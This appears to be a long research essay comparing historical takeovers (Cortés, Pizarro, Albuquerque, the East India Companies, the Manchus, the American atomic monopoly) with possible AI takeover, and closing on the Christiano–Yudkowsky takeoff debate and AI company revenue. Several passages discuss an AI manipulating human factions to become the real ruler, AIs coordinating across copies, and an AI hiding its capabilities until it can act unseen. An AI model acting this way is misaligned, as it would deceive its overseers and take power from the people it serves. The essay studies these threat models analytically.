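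Portugal planned to seize the harbors that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean rather than conquer an empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers to do it with. He exploited local rivalries, as Cortés and Pizarro did, but unlike them he had no help from epidemics, and the technological gap was much smaller. Portuguese ships, armor and cannon were better in some respects, but in several battles the other side had more guns. Ships probably helped most by letting a small force choose where to fight and leave if the fight went badly.

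Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, but this overstates his success. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but failed to capture Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515. Without Aden, Portugal could not close the Red Sea, and by mid-century large amounts of pepper were again reaching the Mediterranean through it.

### Disease, technology and allies

Kokotajlo does not think technology alone explains these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country much better than he did. He suggests that the Spaniards and Portuguese also had more practice at this kind of campaign. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

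He later tested some of these ideas by writing down predictions before reading a long nineteenth-century history of both Spanish conquests. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he reports that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. The Aztecs gathered intelligence better than he expected, but learned about cavalry, cannon and night fighting by losing battles. He ranked horses as the most useful technology, followed by steel armor, steel weapons and guns. He was surprised by how much the siege of Tenochtitlan depended on a fleet of small ships that the Spaniards built for the lake.

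Most critics of the essay thought it neglected disease. Smallpox and other Old World infections eventually killed most of the native population of the Americas, and Europeans with similar advantages in weapons made little progress in the interior of Africa until the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that even if an epidemic had killed 90% of the Aztecs, the conquistadors would still have faced odds of a thousand to one instead of ten thousand to one. A critic answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its strength, because too few people are left to give orders or bring in the harvest.

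The timing of smallpox in Mexico favors Kokotajlo. Cortés had held the emperor for months before the disease arrived, and it then killed his allies as well as his enemies. But it also greatly weakened the capital before the final siege, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much weight as military resources and strategy. In Peru, disease arrived before the conquest and helped cause the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo briefly added the caveat that such conquests may need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading more history. The caveat seems right for Peru, though civil wars are common enough that it does not rule out much.

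Historians have since moved away from the kind of history that Kokotajlo read first. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, discusses newer work in which historians also use Indigenous sources and question the old picture of a few exceptional Spaniards overcoming an empire. Roughly 99% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan was native. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had their own reasons to destroy the city and may have thought they were using him. A reader of Kokotajlo's follow-up objected that the Spaniards had toppled two recent and unpopular empires but did not really control most of the people in them until much later.

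This makes the conquests less impressive militarily, but no less relevant. In a talk called *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes takeover as a "diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror never has to fight everyone at once. He imagines an AI that advises one human faction against another and becomes the real ruler without any new weapons. The Spaniards eventually broke their treaties with their allies and ruled over them too.

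If the Aztec Empire had five million people, Cortés went from leading 500 people to claiming authority over 10,000 times as many in 28 months. That is 13.3 doublings, or about one every two months, and more than enough to take a project from 0.01% of the world economy to half of it. The comparison overstates Cortés's gain, because being obeyed by a distant town is much less than owning what it produces. Still, his conquest makes it hard to argue that small groups never multiply their power this quickly.

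### The company that ruled India

The English East India Company took much longer but ended up ruling far more people. In the 1750s it sold about £2 million of Asian goods a year, when Britain's national income was on the order of £100 million. Britain had perhaps 4% of gross world product, so the Company's share was below 0.1%.

In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the East India Company's soldiers, most of them Indian, against a Bengali army of around 50,000 at Plassey. Clive had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, a senior Bengali commander, who kept his troops out of the battle and became the new ruler. The Company received about £2.5 million for its help, and Clive received £234,000. The Company's directors in London were about six months away by ship, so they could only react to what he had done.

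After the Company won another victory in 1764, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighboring provinces, which had at least 20 million people. Clive expected the taxes to raise about £3.4 million in the first year, which was roughly a third of the British government's revenue and slightly more than the Company's entire share capital. He expected the Company to clear £1.65 million after paying for troops, officials and allowances to the Indian rulers.

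The Company spent much of this money on soldiers, who conquered more territory for it to tax. It had about 3,000 regular troops around 1750, 67,000 in 1778 and more than 150,000 by 1805. In 1818 it defeated the Marathas, its last major rival in most of India. By the 1850s it directly governed about 150 million people and collected around £30 million a year, roughly half as much as the British government collected. The army in India had about 280,000 men, including the Crown's regiments, and five-sixths of the men were Indian.

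Maddison estimates that India produced 24% of gross world product in 1700 and 16% in 1820, while Britain produced 3% and 5%. The East India Company ruled most of India by 1820, so it had political control over about a tenth of the world economy. Its own share of world output was far smaller. The Indian politician Dadabhai Naoroji estimated that income in British India was about £2 per person in the late 1860s. If that was also true in the 1850s, the Company collected about a tenth of what its subjects earned, or 1% of gross world product. Its value added was smaller still, because it spent part of this revenue on supplies, pensions and interest.

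Investors also valued the East India Company at less than its control of a subcontinent would suggest. Global Financial Data's *Four Centuries of Global Leadership* ranks the Bank of England as the world's largest listed company from 1730 to 1860. Wars absorbed much of the East India Company's revenue, and Parliament limited its dividends.

Parliament's control grew mainly out of the Company's need for money. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. In 1772, after a famine in Bengal and a credit crisis in Europe, it was close to bankruptcy and asked for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law in 1773 that began to regulate how it governed. From 1784, a government board supervised its political and military decisions. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813, and in 1833 told it to stop trading altogether. The Company went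 on governing India, and its shareholders received a fixed dividend out of Indian taxes. In 1857 much of its Bengal army rebelled, and the next year the Crown took over.

India's economy was three times the size of Britain's in 1820, yet the East India Company never seriously tried to use it against Parliament. The Company's directors and most of its shareholders lived under British law, its charter had to be renewed every twenty years, and its ships relied on the Royal Navy. The conquistadors also lost power to their own government. The Spanish crown reduced Cortés's power when he became too rich and popular (Christianity Today, *Hernando Cortés*), and regular colonial government had replaced the conquistadors by the mid-sixteenth century (World History Encyclopedia).

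### Was the Dutch East India Company worth trillions?

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, could also wage war and govern territory. The Dutch state let it build forts, appoint governors, keep an army and sign treaties, and by the mid-1600s it had about 50,000 employees. World History Encyclopedia's *Dutch East India Company* adds that its stock was worth 78 million guilders at its peak, or about $7.9 trillion in modern money. Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing the Most Valuable Companies of All-Time* dates the peak to 1637, during the Dutch tulip craze, and credits the figure to a writer for the investment website The Motley Fool.

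The conversion is wrong by a factor of about 6,000, judging by what a guilder could buy. Leiden Special Collections Blog's *The world's oldest share certificates* puts the purchasing power of a 6,000-guilder share at just over €100,000. At that rate, 78 million guilders is about €1.3 billion. Converting by wages gives a higher figure because people are now much richer. A Dutch laborer earned roughly 250 guilders a year, so 78 million guilders would have paid for 312,000 years of work. At $40,000 a year, that work would cost about $12 billion.

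The most generous comparison measures the company against the economy of its time. Dutch output was perhaps 200 million guilders a year, and Maddison puts the Dutch share of gross world product at about 1% in 1700. On these figures, 78 million guilders was about 0.4% of a year's gross world product, or about $500 billion today. The popular figure of $7.9 trillion would be 6.7% of gross world product, about six times the share of the entire Dutch economy.

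Even the 78 million guilders looks far too high for 1637. The company had raised only about 6.4 million guilders, so its shares would have had to trade at twelve times face value for it to be worth that much. They traded at about twice face value in the early 1630s and four times in the middle of the century. Hart Amsterdam's *The birth of the stock market* gives a multiple of five for the end of the century, which makes the company worth about 32 million guilders.

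### Why none of them took over the world

The Manchu conquest of China was probably the largest takeover of this kind in early modern times. The Manchus, who probably numbered fewer than a million, entered Beijing in 1644 with the help of a Chinese general and then used Chinese soldiers and officials to take the rest of the country. They ruled it until 1912.

| Conqueror | Initial force | Time taken | Rough share of the world's people brought under its rule |
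|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | 500–600 | 2 years | 1% |
| Pizarro | 168 | 1 year to take the capital, 40 to end resistance | 2% |
| Albuquerque | about 1,000 | 9 years | under 0.1% |
| English East India Company | 3,000 at Plassey | about 60 years to dominate India | 12% by the 1850s |
| Manchus | over 100,000 | about 40 years | 25% |

The population figures for the Americas are especially uncertain, but none of these groups came close to ruling half the world. Others had built most of what they gained. Cortés inherited a tribute system, the Company a land tax, and the Manchus a civil service. A small group can take over such a system much faster than it could build one, but to keep growing at the same pace, it then has to find another society to seize.

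Readers of Kokotajlo's talk argued about why this kind of growth stops. One suspected that for about a generation, holding a newly conquered region costs at least as much as it yields. Kokotajlo replied that if this were usually true, there would be no empires. The reader granted this but asked why, then, no empire had ever covered the world. Kokotajlo answered that empires become harder to hold as they grow, because messages take longer to arrive, there are more language barriers, and the rulers' own side tends to split once its enemies are weak and far away.

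On this view, an empire stops growing when the next province costs more to hold than it brings in, and better communications should allow larger empires. A commenter estimated that large premodern empires seldom grew beyond about 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation. The Manchus are a serious exception, since they ruled well over 100 million people for more than two centuries without a telegraph. But they governed a country that already had a common written language and a long history of unity. By 1913 the British Empire, with steamships and telegraph cables, had over 400 million people, still less than a quarter of the world's population.

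Slow communications also helped the conquerors, although they made empires harder to govern. Clive could act first and explain later, and Cortés could defy a governor across the sea. The Incas would hardly have let Pizarro near their emperor if they had known what Cortés did in Mexico. Kokotajlo himself thinks that if the Aztecs had watched the Spaniards in the Caribbean for twenty years, they would have crushed Cortés and even much larger invasions. He also points to Japan, which faced far stronger Western powers in the 1850s but had time to learn from them and modernized without being conquered.

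Other limits do not depend on distance. Commenters on the original essay suggested that takeovers are rarer today partly because powerful states might punish them and partly because there is less to gain. The value of a modern economy lies largely in skills and cooperation, which conquerors can't carry off as they could gold. Rivals can also unite against whoever is winning. Albuquerque, Cortés and Clive all benefited because their enemies feared one another more than they feared a few hundred foreigners, and that advantage shrinks as the foreigners become the main threat.

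An AI might avoid some of these problems by sending a copy of itself to every province instead of a governor with his own ambitions. Kokotajlo also expects AIs to coordinate well even while they compete. But these conquests don't show whether these advantages would be enough, because every conqueror had to govern through other people. They are much better evidence that a small group can seize one large society than that it can then seize all the others.

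## The atomic bomb and other sudden jumps in technology

Cortés and Clive seized one society at a time, but a group with technology far ahead of everything else might overpower many at once. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggests that nobody could gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI without a large discontinuity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A discontinuity is a jump on a technological measure, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress it equals. AI Impacts looked for past discontinuities to find out how often they happen.

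### Turning a jump into years

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked on Facebook and Quora and searched for images of abrupt graphs. They also paid for examples. *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) reported rewards of $50 to $500. For each suggestion, they looked for a measure that people might care about and that had a usable historical record. They left about fifty suggestions for later and ended up with 38 trends, including the height of the tallest structure and the rating of the best chess program.

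To size a jump, they decided whether earlier progress looked like a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated its average rate. For a straight line,

discontinuity = (new record − old record) / yearly progress − years since the old record.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a good example. The first one, discovered in 1911, worked only up to about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record had risen to about 35 kelvin, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new material reached 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the earlier rate but took one, so the discontinuity is 140 years. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the records.

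AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "large" if it equals at least a hundred years of progress, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend. The robustness test excludes jumps that might just reflect patchy data. For example, European book production was well ahead of its trend after the invention of the printing press, but it had been about as far ahead in some earlier centuries.

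### Ten jumps of more than a century

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities in 37 trends. The project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), counts 38 trends, 12 of which had at least one such jump.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 8,500 | Start of a century of pyramid building |
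| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Better cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Unusual military aim |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Planes gained enough range |
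| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | about 130 | New theory of bridge design |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 6,800 | Nuclear energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New class of material |

Some of these jumps happened when ordinary progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners, but could not go nearly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Planes improved for 16 years without affecting the record for the fastest crossing. The first plane with enough range was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace thinks someone who compared the trends for rockets and planes could have predicted the jump from missiles in the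 same way.

Other jumps happened because nobody had wanted the thing enough to build it before. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The size of its jump also depends on the curve used to measure it. Warships had been growing along a hyperbola, which rises ever faster as it approaches a particular date, and against that curve the jump shrinks from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13.

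Grace found that discontinuities were most common in features of products, such as the size of a ship. These trends had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, while the other trends had 0.7. Several famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin did not cause one in American deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, a program that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend. Grace (2015) suggested in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for small improvements. For a similar reason, Paul Christiano expects AI to change the economy gradually.

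The same data also give reason not to expect smooth progress. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 jump, for instance, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace noted that this was a quick observation of the trends and needed checking, but if it is right, a jump often marks the start of faster growth.

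### How common such jumps are

AI Impacts treats its figure of 12 trends out of 38, or 32%, as only a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are. Researchers who ask the public for examples of sudden change, and pay for good ones, will find more of them than researchers who choose technologies at random. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a LessWrong post, objected that nobody would have thought of plotting explosive power before the bomb. Hindsight therefore affects the choice of measures as well as technologies.

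The bound is loose for other reasons too. The researchers could study only part of the history of some trends, so they may have missed jumps. They also left out first appearances, such as the change from no flying machines to one, because any increase from zero would count as infinitely many years of progress.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of them big, or 24% of the sample. He guessed that a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 technologies, or 8%. AI Impacts had already examined seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made big jumps, and three had passed. At that rate, about five of the 12 would pass.

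Sempere's sample is fairer, but his judgments are rougher, since he based them mostly on encyclopedia articles. His percentages also cover a jump at any time in a technology's history, whereas a takeover would need one while AI is becoming able to do most of what people do. Sempere estimated that if a technology ever jumps, it has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. This gives a technology chosen at random about a 1% chance of jumping in any given decade. For AI, he raised the figures to a 30% chance of ever jumping and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, which works out at about 5.5% a decade. He admitted that he had no principled way to make this adjustment, and that the rates might hold only while people do the research.

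Most of the jumps in the table would not have helped anyone become dominant. The first telegraph cable did not make its owners more powerful than a government, and it failed after about a month. The atomic bomb is the most likely exception.

### Eleven doublings at once

Between about the year 800 and 1942, the best explosive improved from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to 1.85 times as powerful. On an exponential trend, that is one doubling every 605 years. The plutonium bomb of 1945, Fat Man, was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. This was roughly 2,400 times the old record, or 11.25 doublings, which would have taken about 6,800 years at that rate. In 2015, AI Impacts put the jump at about 6,000 years, and its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* now gives a rounded figure of 7,000.

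The figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. Leaving out the early data on gunpowder still gives a jump of more than 3,000 years, but a straight line through the first and last chemical explosives gives 3.8 million years. The jump is enormous by all of these estimates, but none is precise.

In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) traced the jump mainly to physics. Splitting the atoms in a kilogram of uranium can release more than ten million times as much energy as exploding a kilogram of TNT. The first bombs could therefore be very inefficient and still far exceed any chemical explosive. Fat Man weighed nearly five tons and split only about a kilogram of its plutonium.

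A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass, so Grace argued that engineers could not have started with a weak atomic bomb and slowly improved it. A commenter replied that weak atomic bombs are possible. The United States later built a nuclear warhead with the power of only about 20 tons of TNT, but even this was hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

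The bomb was not cheaper than conventional explosives, however. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT. Including the factories raises the bomb's cost to $111,000 per ton. These estimates are rough and exclude the planes. The bomb did save aircraft and crews. The US Strategic Bombing Survey calculated after the war that it would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs to do the damage one plane did to Hiroshima.

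### What the bomb cost

The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In its most expensive year, it used 0.4% of American output. The war used 35.8% of output at its peak, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* imply that the country spent about three times as much on tanks as on the bomb.

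Maddison estimates that the United States produced 27% of gross world product in 1950. Its share was probably at least as high in the late 1940s, when Europe and Japan were still recovering from the war. (The popular claim that it produced half usually refers to manufacturing.) If the United States produced between a quarter and a third of gross world product during the war, the Manhattan Project used 0.10 to 0.13% of gross world product in its peak year, a smaller share than General Motors had in 1955.

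But the project was much larger than a laboratory. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, shows that Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, received only 4% of the money. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Wellerstein argues that Germany did not come close to a bomb mainly because it never turned its laboratory research into an industrial program. The American scientists had the support of many engineers and about 130,000 workers, and congressional leaders funded them almost without asking questions.

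### Four years of monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The table gives official American stockpile figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) and estimates of the Soviet stockpile from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

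| Year | American weapons | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |

Older estimates, such as those in Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, are higher, with 110 American weapons in 1948 and 369 in 1950.

Espionage helped the Soviet Union catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, also gave information to Soviet agents. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so the American monopoly might otherwise have lasted five or six. Even with the design, Soviet engineers had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants.

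American officials underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date was mid-1953.

### Proposals to use the bomb

Several prominent people wanted to exploit the monopoly while it lasted. Early in 1946 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would let only firm, trusted allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy a hostile country's ability to build them. Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He expected the Soviet leaders to give way, but thought war would be better before they had the bomb than after. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition,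 told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany.

These proposals rested on a serious argument that the advantage was temporary and that a later war between two countries with large arsenals could kill far more people than a war in 1948. Bostrom later suggested in *Superintelligence* that the United States might have succeeded if it had built up its arsenal quickly and threatened to attack any other country's bomb program. He also thought a gentler plan might have worked, in which the United States offered to give up its monopoly in exchange for a strong world government.

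The American government tried a version of the second plan in June 1946, when it proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic facilities. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Others thought that force could not solve the problem. The physicist Niels Bohr wrote to a friend in 1948 that the new situation "cannot be resolved by war" (quoted in *Nuclear Weapon Risks Briefing*, 2025).

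### A weak arsenal and a reluctant owner

Most people who argued about the American atomic monopoly did not know how few usable bombs there were. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law on atomic energy, complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). In the spring of 1947 it probably had parts for seven, and none was fully assembled.

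Each bomb weighed about five tons, and technicians needed almost a day to put one together, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. Norris (2013) notes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that a B-29 could carry only one bomb. In 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty B-29s that could carry an atomic bomb, all based in New Mexico.

If each bomb did as much damage as the one at Hiroshima, the 50 atomic bombs of 1948 were equivalent to about 105,000 tons of ordinary bombs. The Allies had dropped roughly 1.4 million tons on Germany, which kept fighting until Allied armies occupied it. Atomic attacks would have come much faster and might have caused more shock, but the Soviet Union was far larger than Germany and had just survived a war that killed about 27 million of its people.

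American officers reached a similar conclusion in May 1949. A committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

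The arsenal was weak partly by choice. In September 1945, Air Force planners asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466, for a possible war with the Soviet Union. Groves replied in the War Department's *Memorandum for Major General Lauris Norstad* (1945) that this was excessive. The United States did not have 123 bombs until 1949.

The United States could probably have built more atomic bombs sooner. Shortly before the attack on Hiroshima, Groves expected to produce three or four bombs in September, three or four in October, at least five in November and seven in December. Continuing at seven a month would have brought the total to about 100 by the end of 1946, eleven times the actual number. But according to the historian's blog Restricted Data (2013), the workforce shrank by more than 10,000 around the end of the war and kept falling until late 1946, while Congress and the president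 decided who should run the complex.

Radiation damage to the reactors that made plutonium caused some of the shortfall, so 100 may be too high. In 1948, American scientists tested designs that needed less plutonium and uranium for each bomb. The first mass-produced model went into production in March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin. This helps explain why the arsenal more than tripled that year.

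President Truman also treated the bomb as a last resort. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin, which began in June 1948, he refused to give the military custody of the weapons. The government sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but the planes could not carry atomic bombs. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home. An attack on a recent ally would also have been hard to justify to American voters or to Europeans living within reach of the Soviet army.

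A more ruthless government would therefore have had many more bombs by 1947 or 1948, and could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union. It is much less clear that it could have ruled the world. It would have needed to find every atomic program to keep its monopoly, and the United States did not know how far the Soviet one had got. It would also have needed an army to occupy and govern the Soviet Union. Limits on the arsenal explain most of the American restraint in 1945 and 1946, but those limits remained in 1948 largely because American leaders had not tried very hard to remove them.

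The United States stayed ahead after its nuclear monopoly ended. In 1950 it had about sixty times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, yet it fought the Korean War with conventional forces and reached only a stalemate. As Norris writes, the Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance in nuclear weapons, so no technical lead brought lasting safety.

### Military power without a larger economy

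The atomic bomb added eleven doublings to explosive power per unit of weight, but it did not obviously increase the American share of the world economy. That share was large in the late 1940s because of the country's size, its wartime growth and the destruction elsewhere. By Maddison's estimates, it fell from 27% in 1950 to 22% in 1973 as other countries recovered with the help of American aid. The bomb could destroy factories, but it did not help produce goods. It was therefore a sudden jump on the kind of technical measure AI Impacts asks about, but not an obvious lump in economic value, which is what Hanson asks about.

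The Manhattan Project used only about 0.1% of gross world product, but it allowed one plane to destroy a city. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, with an economy about a third as large as the American one. The bomb barely showed up in economic shares in 1945, but an observer who looked only at explosive power might have expected an American world empire.

The United States had a quarter of the world economy when it built the first atomic bombs, so the Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for a small group that rises on its own. North Korea is a closer test of what a tiny economy can do with such weapons. It produces perhaps 0.03% of gross world product and has around fifty warheads. The warheads make invading North Korea extremely dangerous, but they have not given it control of South Korea.

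## AI companies and the world economy, 2020 to 2026

Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from figures for world output. In 2018 Paul Christiano argued that powerful AI would be easier to predict, because weaker systems would transform the economy before anyone built the strongest ones. If he is right, a single project is unlikely to take everyone by surprise, because its rivals would already be earning large profits from systems nearly as good, which would give them the money and motive to keep up.

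### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it earlier. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI, he thought, would still have an enormous effect. He thought this reasoning had worked well for past technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also argued that if a company can raise money for an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier for an AI that would only transform it, and made huge profits in the meantime.

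He called this a slow takeoff, and his proposed test for it is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. The world economy now grows about 3% a year, and at that rate doubling takes more than two decades. Even in a slow takeoff, the world economy would grow faster than at any time on record.

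Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, in which world output doubles in one year before it has first doubled in four. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus roughly agreed. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, they gave a slow takeoff a 69% chance, about four points less than before Christiano and Yudkowsky debated it. AI Impacts looked for past periods when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, for which the data are little more than guesses about population.

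The test covers the whole economy, so it does not directly measure whether one actor dominates.

### Why output might stay flat until late

Yudkowsky replied in a long online chat in September 2021. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone, with no period of very fast growth beforehand that economists could measure.

Much of Yudkowsky's case was about regulation. He argued that researchers can design a vaccine in a day but need far longer to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designs vaccines in an hour would add almost nothing to output. An AI that could build cheap houses would run into the same planning laws that stop people from building them now. He thought AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car, since a hostile AI would not wait for approval. Christiano thought some countries might well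 refuse to build things, but that the whole world probably wouldn't. He listed factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment as things that AI could help produce in large numbers.

Yudkowsky also expected some AIs to hide what they could do. An AI that can conceal only 95% of its actions has a reason to wait until it can conceal all of them before it acts. A small gain in ability could therefore cause a very large change in behavior, with no sign of it in the economic data beforehand.

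Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about where breakthroughs come from. Yudkowsky thought they often come from odd prototypes at the edge of a large field. The Wright brothers spent a tiny part of what the world spent on transport, and a year before Bitcoin there was no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano answered that such jumps happen where few people have tried. AlphaGo improved suddenly on earlier Go programs because a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers. He argued that once an industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, somebody has already found the easy improvements.

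A critic in the later discussion pointed out that this depends on how one defines a field. After any surprise, a defender of Christiano could say that the particular method was new and therefore uncrowded. Christiano's best reply was that his claim was about totals, and that surprising newcomers account for a small part of all technological progress.

Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted nothing unusual until it was too late to matter. When pressed, they found some predictions they disagreed on. Christiano guessed that coding assistants like Codex, which OpenAI had just released, would start with annual revenue under $10 million and double it every year. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leaped ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano expected annual investment in AI to rise to hundreds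 of billions of dollars and probably trillions, which sounded "pretty darn prohibited" to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky agreed that world economic growth of 10% in a year, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's forecast.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also compared forecasts for whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance, and Christiano initially gave it less than 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Given those forecasts, the result should raise anyone's odds for Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's about fourfold, but only if this one question is a fair test of both. Christiano had said that such a system could arrive well before any large economic effect.

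### Kokotajlo's objection to GDP

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that economic output is the wrong thing to watch because what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of more capable AI, but they may require different capabilities and take different amounts of time to appear, so a claim that they will arrive together needs a supporting argument.

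He gave two scenarios. In the first, companies take years to put new technology to use, but an AI needs much less time to neutralize its opponents. World growth jumps straight from 3% to 300% a year, which fails Christiano's test even though everybody has been alarmed about AI for years. In the second, a government takes over the country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to win. This scenario passes the test, because output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, but there is hardly any warning.

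Kokotajlo's historical example was European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world growth did not speed up noticeably until the nineteenth century. This is a good reason not to treat ordinary growth as a sign of safety, but a weaker reason to expect a takeover to come as a surprise, because the conquests took two centuries and anyone could see them happening.

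Christiano told Kokotajlo that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could deploy them widely in the months or years before better versions arrived. AI companies' revenue is an early way to check this, because it can rise long before national statistics do. It also pays for the computers that any project needs.

### Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

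The table shows annualized revenue, or run rate, which is roughly the latest month's revenue times twelve. Executives of both companies have given round figures for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

| End of period | OpenAI (billions of dollars) | Anthropic (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | under 0.1 | about 0 |
| 2023 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 |
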